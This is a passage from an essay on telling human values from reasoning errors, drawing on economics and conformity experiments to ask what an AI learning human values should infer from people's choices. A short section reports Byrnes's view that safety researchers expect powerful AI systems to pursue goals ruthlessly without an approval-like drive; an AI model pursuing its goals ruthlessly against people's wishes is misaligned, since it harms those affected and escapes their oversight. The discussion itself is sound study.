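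The essay's other two cases are about harm. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Many people would flip a switch to send it down a track where it will kill one, but would not push a man in front of it to stop it. In 2009, two computer scientists published a program that could justify not pushing him. Goetz thought they had gone to a lot of trouble to cripple a reasoning system with human irrationality, but he admitted that whether it was irrational was the very question being debated. The last case is a choice between one person being tortured for 50 years and an unimaginably large number of people each getting a speck of dust in the eye. Most people choose the specks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argued that the specks add up to something worse than the torture, while others said that rounding tiny harms down to zero is part of what humans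 value.

Goetz was uncomfortable with where his first essay led. In the discussion of the second, he pointed out that if a person can't be divided into values and procedures, then nobody can improve human reasoning, because better reasoning would give different answers, which would count as wrong. He hoped for a general procedure for sorting values from errors, but thought people would first have to agree that only utilitarian ethics, which judges acts by the total good they do, is valid. That agreement would be hard to get, since people disagree about whether to push the man.

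One reply to his worry was that we can show some judgments are wrong without consulting people's values, as when people misread medical screening tests or fall for questions like the one about Linda the bank teller. This seems right, so full inclusion is too strong as a claim about beliefs. But the reply doesn't help with the trolley case, because the only evidence about what people value is what they do and say, and when that evidence conflicts, we have no other evidence to settle the matter.

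### Explaining odd behaviour by its costs

Economists have another way to explain behavior without calling it an error. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, are stable over time and the same for everyone. When behavior differs between people or changes over time, an economist should therefore look for a difference in prices or incomes. Stigler and Becker would not add the professor's odd habit to his values, as Goetz would, but would look for some disadvantage to being elsewhere in the room.

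In Stigler and Becker's model, people want things like health, prestige or the enjoyment of music, which they produce from goods, time and skill. They want the goods only as a means to these things, and how much of their goods and time each one takes depends on their circumstances. Someone who listens to a lot of good music usually comes to want more of it, and the model explains this apparent change of taste as a gain in skill. It writes the enjoyment of music as M = M(t, S), where t is the time spent listening and S is a skill that grows with past listening. As S rises, the same amount of enjoyment takes less time to produce, so the person consumes more of it, with the same tastes as before.

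Heroin works the other way. Each dose reduces the user's capacity for euphoria, so he needs more heroin to feel the same amount. If this hardly reduces how much euphoria he seeks, he takes more and more heroin and gets less and less from it. Stigler and Becker conclude that a user who correctly foresaw all this would be worse off if someone kept him from the drug.

They explain habit by the cost of making decisions. Suppose a shopper looks around for the cheapest supplier, then keeps going back to the same one while its price slowly creeps up. If a search costs C, the item costs p and the price rises by a fraction δ with each purchase, total cost is lowest when the shopper makes about

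r = √(2C / δp)

purchases between searches. With a search that costs $10 in time and trouble, a $5 item and a 1 percent rise each time, r is 20. An observer who saw only the twentieth purchase would see someone paying about a fifth more than necessary out of habit.

The worker who missed her $100 fits this pattern. Suppose she values the attention it takes to read an email from the payroll office at $1, and one such email in 200 contains a $100 offer. Reading them all would take $200 worth of attention for every $100 she gained. So she can like money and still miss the bonus without making a mistake.

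This approach still allows for error. Stigler and Becker say that advertising leaves tastes unchanged and works by making people believe, correctly or not, that they will get more out of a product. A customer who buys a necklace because an advertisement misled her about the prestige it would bring has made a mistake, even though her tastes are stable. In their model the mistake is in what she knows, so anyone who wants to help her has to look for it there.

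### When a theory fits everything

Sen's *Rational Fools*, published the same year (1977), attacked the habit of inferring a preference from every choice. Economists who rely on revealed preference define a person's utility as higher for whatever the person chooses. By that definition, an egoist, a raving altruist and a class-conscious militant all maximise their own utility, in what Sen calls an "enchanted world of definitions". He calls this "a remarkably mute theory" because it explains behaviour by preferences that are themselves defined by behaviour. The greedy decomposition is the extreme case, since it rewards people for doing exactly what they do.

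Sen conceded that the theory is not completely empty, because it requires choices to be consistent. A person who picks x over y and then promptly picks y over x has been inconsistent. But such inconsistency is hard to detect outside a laboratory. People like variety, so someone who has fish on Monday and chicken on Tuesday hasn't contradicted herself. If the economist waits longer between the two choices, the person's tastes may have changed. Sen thought a poll of economists would find some who believed nothing could refute the theory, some who believed nothing had refuted it yet, and some who believed it was obviously false.

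Stigler and Becker are less exposed to this charge, since they don't allow themselves the excuse that tastes change. They also make predictions that could fail, such as that a tax should barely reduce the use of a harmfully addictive good but greatly reduce the use of a beneficially addictive one. Their theory helps explain the worker's behaviour if there is separate evidence that reading the emails was too much trouble, for instance if someone times her at her desk and finds that she gets 200 of them for every offer. If the only evidence is that she didn't read them, the economist has merely renamed the behaviour.

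Even the consistency rule is not enough on its own, as the philosopher John Broome showed in 1991. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) reconstructs his argument. Maurice would rather stay home than go to Rome, go to Rome than go mountaineering, and go mountaineering than stay home. His preferences form a circle, so he seems irrational. But Maurice explains that staying home when he could have gone to Rome is merely restful, whereas staying home when he could have gone mountaineering is cowardly. If these are two different outcomes, he can rank all four without a circle: home instead of Rome, then Rome, then mountaineering, then home instead of mountaineering.

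Some redescriptions like this are plainly right. In an example of Sen's, a guest chooses a large apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but then a small apple over a large one, because the host will get whatever is left and taking the large one would be rude. Nobody who understood this would call the guest irrational. Behavioural economists often infer that people are irrational when their choices don't fit a standard economic model. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* draws on Sen to examine that inference, which would be mistaken at least in the guest's case.

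But redescribing outcomes this way can make any set of choices consistent. If the worker returns a form on Monday and ignores an identical one on Friday, we can say that returning a form on a Friday is a different outcome from returning one on a Monday, and she is consistent again. If people may draw any distinction they like, the consistency rule forbids nothing, which Broome calls the emptiness problem.

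Broome suggested two ways to limit the distinctions. The stricter one treats two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. The looser one lets people draw the distinction but requires them to be indifferent between the outcomes unless they have a good reason to prefer one. Both stop the worker from appealing to the day of the week, provided that weekdays are not worth caring about. Deciding that they are not means judging some preferences unreasonable even when they are perfectly consistent. Broome took this as an argument against followers of David Hume who hold that any consistent set of preferences is rational.

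James Dreier tried to rescue the Humean view by asking what Maurice himself cares about. Maurice's choices are fine if he minds turning down the mountains, but irrational if he hadn't noticed that they went in a circle. To tell which is true, Dreier asks whether Maurice would rather stay home, having turned down Rome, than go mountaineering, even though he could never face exactly that choice. Mamou objects with the example of a woman who makes the same three choices for another reason. She loves skiing and would take it over staying home in any circumstances, but in Rome she gets homesick if she knows that she could have stayed home. She fails Dreier's test, though her reason seems as good as Maurice's. Mamou concludes that we can't use decision theory to judge whether a description of the options is a good one, because the theory starts from a description that is assumed to capture everything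 relevant to the person. Armstrong and Mindermann would call whatever we do use to judge the description a normative assumption.

### Two proposed dividing lines, tried on risk aversion

Stigler and Becker left attitudes to risk out of their survey and called the subject one of the richest sources of ad hoc assumptions about tastes. It is also the subject on which people argue most persistently about whether they are defending a value or a bias. The anonymous online essay *Terminal Bias* (2012) argued that risk aversion is a bias. A planner that only tries to avoid the worst outcome needs far less computation than one that weighs every outcome by its probability, and it does well against clever opponents, as in chess. The essay argued that we avoid risk because our ancestors competed with clever opponents, and that we should weigh probabilities instead now that we can. It dismissed the desire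 for justice in the same way, as a rough instinct for rewarding cooperators and punishing cheats. Its author then noticed, with some alarm, that the argument works just as well against love and friendship.

Commenters pointed out that "risk aversion" covers at least two things. One commenter described an agent whose utility is the square root of the number of paperclips it has. A lottery gives it 9 or 25 paperclips with equal probability, an average of 17. The average utility is (3 + 5)/2 = 4, which is the utility of 16 guaranteed paperclips. The agent will therefore take 16.5 guaranteed paperclips over the lottery, and it makes no mistake, because each extra paperclip adds less utility than the one before. People who insure their houses may value money in the same way.

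An agent that prefers a sure 16 paperclips to the lottery is doing something else, since the two have equal utility for it. Another commenter showed that, under a standard axiom of decision theory, this agent would also turn down a slightly better lottery. If it still takes the sure 16 when the chance of winning 25 paperclips rises to 55 percent, it gives up about 0.8 of a paperclip for certainty, because the lottery then has an average utility of 4.1, equivalent to a sure 16.8 paperclips.

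An agent that gives up expected gains for certainty may be biased, or it may value certainty. One answer in the discussion was that values concern outcomes and biases concern thought processes. If the agent cares only about paperclips, accepting fewer of them on average in return for certainty is a flaw in how it chooses. But a person who takes the sure thing might say that she enjoys having chosen safely, and a commenter defended adding a bonus for this to the utility function, attached to the choice rather than its outcome. The proposed distinction would count her enjoyment as a bias only because the bonus is attached to the choice. She could easily avoid this by describing the outcomes in more detail, as Maurice did. Winning 9 after turning down a sure 16 is a more painful outcome than just getting 9, and a night spent worrying about the draw is an outcome too.

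The distinction also fails for people who openly value a process. A chess player who wants to win usually doesn't want someone to whisper the best moves to her, even though she would get a better result. It would be strange to call this preference a bias. The distinction works best for errors that nobody wants to defend, such as a mistake in adding up the odds.

The first comment beneath *Human errors, human values* made the other proposal. If we judge two situations to be exactly alike but react to them differently, the difference is an error, and we have to pick one reaction and apply it to both. People who would push the man in front of a trolley but not in front of a subway train have made a mistake somewhere. We can find such errors without a theory of ethics, using only judgements the person already accepts, but the test doesn't show which reaction to keep.

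The question gets harder when people disagree about whether two cases are alike. Utilitarians think that flipping the switch and pushing the man are the same in every way that matters, while others think that using someone's body to stop a trolley is a different kind of act. A commenter proposed a similar comparison for the dust specks. Suppose each person could have their speck removed at a risk of terrible injury so tiny that, on average, one person in the whole vast population would suffer it. Most people would presumably accept, since the risk is far smaller than that of crossing the road. The result would be one ruined life in exchange for removing all the specks, which is the trade they refused before. Someone who wants to keep both reactions can reasonably say that accepting a risk for oneself is different from handing a stranger over to a torturer, and this is again a claim about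 which distinctions count.

Risk aversion can also be seen as either an error or a value. A person may pay much more to raise her chance of a prize from 99 to 100 percent than from 50 to 51. If each percentage point should be worth the same to her, she has made an error. But if certainty also lets her stop worrying, she gets something extra for the higher price. Asking her which is true would be a good start, and the comparison at least gives her a definite question to answer.

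*Terminal Bias* ends without a sharp line between biases and values. It suggests a continuum instead, on which an inclination is more of a bias the more it interferes with everything else the person wants. By this measure, hindsight bias does harm and has little benefit, while love mostly takes time and energy. One commenter replied that love had damaged their career and that they didn't regret it. The measure can account for this, but only if we already know how much the commenter values love.

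### A theory of errors from evolution

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (2025) proposes to settle the matter scientifically. For an AI system trying to learn human values, it recommends defining them as the evolved preferences of a social species. These include both what individuals want for themselves and the compromises, such as fairness, that let them live in groups. Evolutionary psychology would then also supply a "theory of errors", under which preferences that suited our ancestors' conditions are likely to go wrong where conditions have changed.

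Goetz tried the same test fifteen years earlier, with the same results. It correctly counts fear of the robotic snakes as an error, since fear of snakes protected people from venom and these snakes are harmless. But contraception, which the proposal does not discuss, is also a clear mismatch between evolved desires and the modern world. If people had evolved with contraceptives, they would presumably want children more and sex for its own sake less. Applied consistently, the test would require the AI to treat couples' use of contraception as a mistake.

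Kindness raises a similar difficulty. According to the proposal, concern for the welfare of AI systems is a category error, because moral feelings evolved for dealing with other evolved creatures, which have interests of their own, whereas we can build an AI to want only what is good for us. This is meant as practical advice, not as a moral truth. But kindness to unrelated strangers, which is Goetz's example, also operates outside the conditions that produced it, and most people who feel it would not want it corrected. A critic in the comments made a related point about caring for all of humanity, which is a recent and unusual attitude. Anyone who derives human values from our evolutionary past is likely to find a good deal of tribalism there. Earlier in the discussion, the proposal's author had answered the objection that human values conflict by saying that the definition covers only what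 the great majority of people share and does not address the rest.

The proposal considers the case of sugar and fat. It imagines the AI asking whether to let people eat themselves to death, serve the preferences they would have if they had fully adapted to modern life, or invent better weight-loss drugs. It admits that evolutionary psychology doesn't really answer this, and falls back on asking what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, a kind of idealised preference it had set out to replace. The essay also notes that most people welcome some warning labels and nagging about food, because they like sugar but do not want to die. Sugar differs from contraception in this respect, since few couples who use contraception wish that somebody would stop them. But that difference depends on what people think of their own behaviour, not on the evolutionary history of either appetite.

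## Do people value conformity and self-image more than money?

People may also leave money unclaimed because they care what they and others think of their behaviour. In the discussion beneath *how an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable*, the commenter who proposed to bite the bullet claimed that most people want to conform, or at least to keep a pleasant self-image, more than they want to be rich. Taken literally, this is hard to test, because people choose between some amount of money and some amount of embarrassment, not once and for all between being rich and fitting in. The worker might leave $100 unclaimed to avoid a colleague's sneer but put up with a year of sneers for $100,000. To test the claim, we need to know how much money people will give up, how many will do so, and what they get in return.

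### Giving up money to fit in, in theory

Bernheim (1994), in *A Theory of Conformity*, proposed that people care about their own consumption and about their status, which depends on what others think they are like. Others cannot see that directly, so they infer it from what a person does. Cartwright (2005), in *On the Emergence of Social Conformity*, writes out Bernheim's utility function for a person whose true taste is t and who chooses action x. In slightly simpler notation it is

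u(x, t) = g(x − t) + λ E[h(b) | x]

Here g is the satisfaction the person gets from the action itself, which is greatest when x matches t. Others see x and attribute the taste b to the person, and h(b) is the esteem they give someone with that taste. The weight λ is how much the person cares about esteem.

Suppose taste in clothes in an office is spread evenly from 0 (pyjamas) to 2 (white tie), and colleagues think best of people whose taste is 1 (a dark suit). Discomfort is the square of the distance between what people wear and what they like, and lost esteem is the square of the distance between their apparent taste and 1. If everyone wears a suit, colleagues can't infer anyone's taste from it, so each wearer loses the average amount of esteem, which is 1/3. A man who would rather wear pyjamas gives up 1 unit of comfort by wearing the suit. If he wore pyjamas, his colleagues would know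 his taste and he would lose a full unit of esteem. The suit therefore saves him 2/3 of a unit of esteem, and he wears it if λ, the weight he puts on esteem relative to comfort, is above 1.5. Everyone else then wears a suit too, as long as colleagues assume that anyone who doesn't has an extreme taste, so an observer can't tell from their clothes what any of them likes to wear.

Akerlof and Kranton (2000), in *Economics and Identity*, add a person's sense of self to the utility function. Under their simplest model, the worker who leaves $100 unclaimed in an office where people look down on chasing small bonuses may have two reasons for doing so. Claiming it would hurt her self-image by breaking a rule she has absorbed about what people like her do. It would also irritate a colleague who lives by the same rule, and he could relieve his irritation by mocking her.

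Suppose the money is worth 100 to her, breaking the rule would hurt her by 60, and being mocked would hurt her by 90. Her claim would bother the colleague by 20, and mocking her would take him 5 in effort, so he would do it. Claiming is then worth 100 − 60 − 90 = −50, and she gives up $100 to fit in. If a manager added a penalty of 16 for mockery, the colleague would keep quiet, and she would claim and come out 40 ahead. But if breaking the rule hurt her by 120 instead of 60, she would leave the money alone even if nobody could find out. In the first case she gives up the money only because she would also be mocked, while in the second her self-image is enough to stop her. She files no form in either case, but a secret offer would distinguish them because she would accept it only in the first.

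Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, add that people judge each other's motives as well as their actions. In their model, a person who does a good deed gets some satisfaction from the deed, some from any payment, and some from what others conclude about how generous and how greedy she is. The model applies equally well when she judges herself. She will later remember what she did better than why she did it, so she can use her actions now to persuade her future self that she is generous. A payment weakens the evidence that she is generous, because she might have done the deed for the money, so offering people more money can lead them to do fewer good deeds.

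Bénabou and Tirole cite a 2005 experiment in which the economists Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson asked 238 people to join a blood-donor programme. Without payment, 52 percent of the women agreed. When offered about $7, only 30 percent did, but when they could pass the money on to a charity, 53 percent did. So roughly one woman in five would give blood for nothing but not for $7. Among men, 28 percent agreed without payment and 37 percent with it, a difference that could be chance. Bénabou and Tirole explain the difference between the sexes by supposing that women care more about seeming kind, to others or to themselves, but the experiment did not measure this.

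Evidence from Swiss elections suggests that some people vote partly because they care what others think of them. When Switzerland introduced voting by mail, voting became easier, but neighbours could no longer see who had voted. Turnout did not rise overall, and in small communes it fell. People who voted only to think well of themselves would have had no reason to stop.

Kaj Sotala's essay *The curse of identity* (2011) makes the stronger claim that as soon as we adopt a goal, our brains quietly replace it with the goal of looking like someone who pursues it. A student who thinks she is studying to earn more may really want to feel ambitious, and she can get that feeling by enrolling and suffering over her books without doing the work. Sotala himself signed up for about twice the recommended number of courses, learned to feel guilty about resting, and burned out. Many readers will recognise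 themselves in this, but the evidence is one person's reading of his own motives. The claim also faces the emptiness problem again, because almost any failure can be redescribed as success at looking busy. Testing it requires a case in which fitting in costs a known amount.

### When the right answer pays

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch seated a student among six to eight actors and asked everyone to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. On some trials the actors all gave the same wrong answer. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that Asch's 123 subjects answered wrongly in 36.8 percent of those trials, and that the average across 44 close replications was 25 percent.

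In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons for going along with a group. People may want the others to accept them, or they may think the others are probably right. Only someone with the first motive gives anything up to fit in. A student who starts to doubt his eyes when seven people disagree with him is using the group as evidence, and would do so even if he did not care what they thought of him.

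Asch's subjects lost no money by answering wrongly. Franzen and Mader repeated the study with 210 students at the University of Bern, each of whom sat with five actors and judged ten sets of lines. In six of the ten, the actors all gave the same wrong answer. Everyone received 20 Swiss francs for coming, and a random half also received one franc, about a dollar, for each correct answer.

Students answered wrongly in 33 percent of the six trials without the extra money and in 25 percent, or about 1.5 trials, with it. Almost nobody made a mistake when the actors answered correctly, so the group's influence cost the average paid student about 1.5 francs. Whenever a paid student saw the right answer and gave the wrong one, not standing out was worth more than a franc to them. That happened in at most a quarter of the paid trials, because students may sometimes have believed the group. A franc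 is also very little money, and Franzen and Mader say that larger rewards might reduce the errors further or eliminate them.

These numbers don't support the claim about most people. Two thirds of the answers were correct even when students earned nothing for being honest. The commenter offered self-image as a fallback in case conformity alone was too strong a claim, but the two can conflict in Asch's setup. Some of the students who disagreed with the group may have been protecting a view of themselves as honest or independent.

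Franzen and Mader also gave the students a questionnaire that measures how much people need others' approval. If a taste for approval caused the errors, students with high scores should have made more of them. Overall they did not, though there was a small effect among women. The questionnaire may be a poor measure, but the result is some evidence against the idea that conformity is a stable taste that some people have more of than others.

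Paying for accuracy can help separate Deutsch and Gerard's two motives. People who follow a group to be accepted then have a reason to stop. Those who follow it because it may be right have a reason to consider its answers more carefully, at least when they are unsure themselves. Robert Baron and colleagues found both effects in 1996. They asked 90 people to identify suspects alongside two actors who gave wrong answers, and promised some participants $20 for scoring in the top 12 percent. The prize cut conformity by about half, to 15 percent, on easy questions and increased it on hard ones. In a later online experiment, 391 people answered trivia questions for up to $3 each and could see the most popular answer. Higher rewards made them agree with the majority more often, even though they weren't answering in front of anyone.

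Franzen and Mader call the earlier evidence on payment inconclusive and contradictory. Separating the two motives resolves some of the contradictions, but not all. In one study, for example, individual rewards made people less likely to follow others when predicting stock prices, which is surely a hard task.

After the lines, the Bern students answered five political questions that had no correct answer. When the actors said that trade unions should have more power, 72 percent of the students agreed, compared with 29 percent when the actors said the opposite. Across all five questions, the actors shifted the students' answers by an average of 38 percentage points. No money depended on these answers, so they don't show how much the students would pay to conform. The students may not even have given anything up by agreeing, since a student whose mind the actors had changed was saying what she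 thought. In *Understanding conformity*, Bernheim and Exley contrast theories in which people keep their own tastes and adapt their behaviour with theories in which the group changes those tastes.

### Paying to leave quietly

The students in Bern had to disagree with five people to their faces. In *What you don't know won't hurt me*, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) studied a situation with much less pressure. They gave each of 40 students at Carnegie Mellon University $10 to divide with another student. The recipient would not learn who had made the decision and could not retaliate. The average gift was $2.40. Thirty percent of the students gave half and 33 percent gave nothing.

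Before telling the receivers about the game, the researchers offered the givers the option to take $9 and leave. The receiver would then get nothing and never hear that there had been money to share. Eleven of the 40 givers accepted. If money is all that matters, nobody should accept, because a selfish person does better by keeping the whole $10, and a generous one by keeping $9 and giving away $1.

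Two of the eleven had planned to keep everything, and paid $1 so that a stranger would not find out. The other nine had planned to share, and any of them who had meant to give more than $1 kept more by leaving than they would have by sharing. A student who had planned to give $5 would have kept $4 more. If that student didn't care about the receiver's welfare, looking fair was worth at least $5 to them when the receiver would know what they did, and leaving cost them only $1.

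A second study tested whether the receiver's knowledge was the reason. In one version, receivers got any gift as part of their payment for a different task, so they could not know that anyone had chosen whether to give it. Only one giver took the $9. This is evidence against self-image as the main motive, because a student who wanted to feel generous would have had about as much reason to avoid the secret game as the open one.

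Dana and colleagues compare their result with a 1973 study in which a caller who sounded African American told white Americans that he had dialled the wrong number with his last dime and needed a tow truck. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help once he asked, but also more likely to hang up before he could ask for help.

Dana and colleagues suggest that caring about appearances is useful so often that it becomes automatic, and that we cannot turn it off when it stops being useful. This could explain why some students gave up a dollar to manage the opinion of a stranger who would never know who they were. The paper borrows an example from the philosopher Jon Elster, that most people would not pick their nose in view of a passing train. If so, the students' dollar is hard to classify, like the professor's trips to the corner of his lecture room. They may have spent it on something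 they valued, or they may have lost it to a habit that is usually useful but wasn't here. Most of the students, 29 of 40, turned the offer down, and Dana and colleagues do not deny that some of them cared about the receiver.

### An app that many of its users would pay to get rid of

The sums are larger in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They then asked them to imagine a larger study in which other students at their university would give up the app too. The answers could have real consequences, so the students had a reason to be honest. The table gives the averages for active users.

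| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to quit if the other participants have been asked to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay to make all participants quit, themselves included | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would pay something for this | 60% | 46% |

The third row shows that the average TikTok user is $24 worse off than she would be if nobody on campus used it. She stays because quitting alone would leave her another $55 worse off, for a total loss of $79. The same calculation for Instagram gives a loss of $53 for being the only one without it. An economist who had only the first row would conclude that students enjoy TikTok and that it makes them better off.

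Of these experiments, this one comes closest to supporting the commenter's claim, because it shows that people put a substantial price on not being the odd one out. But it hardly shows that they like to conform, since most TikTok users would pay to get rid of the thing they are conforming to. When the researchers asked why they still used the app, the most common reason was fear of missing out. That fear may be partly justified, because a student who leaves may miss invitations, and partly a mistake about what would happen.

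The sample was not typical, however. Only 57 percent of those who started the TikTok survey, and 46 percent of those who started the Instagram one, chose to join the part that involved quitting the app, and people who are willing to quit may dislike the apps more than others do. The students also thought the larger Instagram study had only about a 45 percent chance of happening. Bursztyn and colleagues argue that this made their estimates too cautious, because students who thought the study was more likely to happen were more eager for everyone to quit. To check that the students weren't just hostile to technology companies, they ran the same experiment with map apps, which don't leave out people who don't use them. On average, students did not want map apps to disappear.

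Cartwright's model shows how people can end up in this position. In it, people choose whether to conform, and those who do also judge others by the same standard. If a few people start, those who lose little by conforming join them to gain esteem. That raises the pressure on the rest, until even people with unusual tastes give in. Under some conditions everyone conforms, although everyone would be much better off if nobody did. A preference model in which each person wants to conform will correctly describe all of these choices, but a helper who used it to design a better campus would get the wrong answer.

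### Does it depend on the culture?

The commenter conceded that the claim might not hold in every culture. Error rates in the Asch experiment vary less across countries than one might expect. Franzen and Mader report rates of 25 percent among 40 male students in Japan, 35 percent among 95 students in Bosnia and Herzegovina, and 33 percent in their own experiment in Switzerland. The 25 percent average in the close replications comes mostly from male students in the United States, so the Japanese students conformed no more than the Americans, despite Japan's reputation for putting the group first.

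Franzen and Mader conclude that group influence is universal, which is a lot to infer from students in a few countries. A broader 1996 analysis by Rod Bond and Peter Smith, covering 133 studies in 17 countries, found more conformity in collectivist countries. The experiments that paid for correct answers used tasks and rewards too different to show whether people in one country would give up more money to fit in than people in another.

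Culture probably matters more for what people conform to. Cartwright observed in 2005 that men in London typically wore dark suits to work, while men in Paris seemed to wear what they liked. Self-image also varies with culture. Akerlof and Kranton describe experiments at the University of Michigan in which a man bumped into male students in a corridor and insulted them. Afterwards, students from the American South had higher levels of a stress hormone and were more likely than Northerners to worry that the experimenter thought them unmanly. They would probably never see the experimenter again, so Akerlof and Kranton think the insult hurt the students' view of themselves.

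The rules can also change within a generation. In 1970, two thirds of either American women or American men would have had to change jobs for the sexes to be evenly spread across occupations. By 1990 the figure was 53 percent, and Akerlof and Kranton attribute much of the drop to changing ideas about which jobs suit men and women. If a preference model had recorded a woman's choice of nursing over law in 1965 as a taste for nursing, it could have been badly out of date by 1990.

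### An innate drive for approval

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes that a single innate drive lies behind much of this. He thinks the brain has built-in signals that make pain bad and eating when hungry good, and that one of these signals, which he calls Approval Reward, responds to other people's feelings about us. I feel good if someone paying attention to me seems pleased, and bad if she seems displeased. The signal then spreads to situations where she is absent and I only imagine what she would think. According to Byrnes, this happens perhaps thousands of times a day, and it makes people proud of following rules when nobody is watching. On this account, conformity and self-image, which the commenter treated as alternatives, come from the same source.

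The drive also affects which of their own desires people endorse. Someone may want sweets and wish that she didn't. Byrnes argues that the desires we endorse are mostly the ones our friends and idols would admire if they could see into our heads. He thinks even saving up for a car is pleasant from the first day, mainly because savers are proud of their plan and tell their friends about it, or imagine telling them.

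If this is right, it is a mistake to ask whether people value approval more than money. The same drive can make one person leave a bonus unclaimed and another work for a fortune, depending on whom they admire. Byrnes gives the example of taking a highly paid job to give the money away. Outsiders used to assume that people who said they were doing this really wanted the salary and the status. He suggests that the practice became more common once a community admired it.

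Byrnes offers this mainly to explain a disagreement about AI. Many safety researchers expect powerful AI systems to pursue their goals ruthlessly, but others point out that neither humans nor today's language models behave that way. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward keeps humans from being ruthless, and that language models show something similar because they learned by imitating humans. Systems that learn mainly from rewards would lack it unless programmers built it in, which he says nobody yet knows how to do.

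Byrnes's account is still a hypothesis. He places the drive in small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, but he calls those groups hypothetical and says the details of how the drive works in humans remain open. The account easily explains why people care what an anonymous stranger thinks, but the students who took $9 and left are harder for it to explain. If imagined disapproval hurt nearly as much as real disapproval, keeping the receiver from finding out would not have helped them much, since their friends would presumably think no better of someone who paid a dollar to avoid sharing. Perhaps they did not imagine their friends at all, or perhaps disapproval hurts much less when the person who might feel it will never know.

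## If people want to conform, why do they leave easy conformity undone?

Armstrong's reply to the commenter does not depend on how much money people would give up to fit in. Even if they would give up a lot, they are still bad at fitting in, and a model of what they value has to allow for that.

The alien reasons that people who pass up easy profits do not want to be rich. But people also pass up easy ways to fit in. They forget their colleagues' names, tell the wrong joke at dinner and don't find out what others are wearing to a wedding. The same reasoning would imply that they do not want to fit in either, so a desire to fit in could not explain why they passed up the profits.

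The commenter could answer that people want to fit in but often fail, which is surely true. By the same reasoning, people can want money and fail to get it, so missed profits are no longer evidence that they want something else more.

A superintelligent conformist would also rarely have to choose between approval and money. If the worker's colleagues look down on people who chase small bonuses, she can fill in the form at home and never mention it. Her wish for their approval explains the unclaimed $100 only if she couldn't hide the claim or didn't think of a way to. (If she would be ashamed to claim it even in secret, her self-image is stopping her.) So the commenter's explanation often still depends on people overlooking things.

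### Adding values to explain what she leaves undone

Suppose a birthday card is going round the worker's office on the day the form is due. The table shows how each option affects her money and her standing with her colleagues, in units she values equally.

| Option | Money | Standing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claim the bonus at her desk | 100 | −150 | −50 |
| Claim it from home, unseen | 100 | 0 | 100 |
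| Sign the birthday card | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Claim from home and sign the card | 100 | 30 | 130 |

She does nothing. If she wants only money, she falls 100 short of the best she could do. Adding a desire for standing explains why she doesn't claim at her desk, but it also makes her look worse at getting what she wants, because she has now failed to sign the card as well and falls 130 short.

Changing the weights of the two values doesn't explain why she would do nothing. Claiming from home and signing the card gives her more of both, so it ranks higher as long as she cares at all about either. A conflict between two values can explain a choice only if no available option was better for both.

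The modeller could give her more values, such as a hatred of secrecy, which takes 120 off claiming from home, and a hatred of looking eager to please, which takes 40 off signing the card. Claiming from home now totals −20, signing the card −10 and doing both −30, so doing nothing is her best option. But on Monday she comes to the team photograph in green because she forgot that everyone had agreed on blue. Wearing blue would have involved no secrecy or flattery, so the model needs yet another value.

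The modeller can keep adding values until everything the worker does scores higher than everything she leaves undone. If the only evidence for the added values is the choices they explain, they amount to a desire to do whatever she does, which is the greedy decomposition again. Money and approval are different because she can pursue them well or badly, and a person with ordinary memory and attention will almost always pursue them less well than possible. This is a claim about people, not a theorem. A very simple creature in a very simple world might do everything possible to get what it wants, and a model in which the worker values nothing would also leave no shortfall.

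### Conforming to norms that others do not hold

To fit in, people have to know what others approve of, and they are often wrong about it. In a well-known study published in 1993, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked students in all four years at Princeton University how comfortable they were with drinking on campus, and how comfortable they thought the average student was. Schroeder and Prentice (1998) recount in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* that students rated themselves as less comfortable than both the average student and their own friends, which cannot be true of students in general. Over time, the men's private attitudes moved towards the view they wrongly attributed to the average student.

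Psychologists call this *pluralistic ignorance*, meaning that most people privately hold one opinion and wrongly believe that most others hold the opposite one. Schroeder and Prentice tested whether telling students about it would change how much they drank. In their first week at Princeton, 452 students watched a short video and discussed drinking for 20 minutes. Some groups talked about the misperception, and the others talked about how to make responsible decisions. Four to six months later, 143 of the students answered a questionnaire. Those who had discussed the misperception reported 3.1 drinks a week on average, and the rest reported 5.1.

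The difference only just reached statistical significance, and its cause is unclear. By then, students' estimates of the average student's comfort had moved closer to their own by about the same amount in both groups, so the discussion had not left students with a more accurate picture of their peers than the other group had. Schroeder and Prentice think the discussion may have weakened the pressure to drink, because a norm influences people less when they know that not everyone supports it.

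The evidence from Saudi Arabia is stronger, because people there gave something up. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott invited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to sessions of about 30 in a Riyadh hotel. The men in each session came from the same area, and on average each knew 15 of the others. In an anonymous survey, 87 percent agreed that "women should be allowed to work outside the home". The men then guessed how many others in the room had agreed, with a $20 gift card for the best guess. The average guess was 63 percent.

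The researchers showed a random half of the men the true figure for their session. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matched Saudi women with jobs. Of the men who had seen the figure, 32 percent chose the service, compared with 23.5 percent of those who had not. The information raised the share from 21 to 34 percent among men who had not overestimated support. The share fell slightly among those who had, though the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

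Three to five months later, 16 percent of the informed men said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the other men. Six percent said their wives had interviewed for one, compared with 1 percent. Nine percent said their wives were employed outside the home, compared with 7 percent, a difference that could easily be chance.

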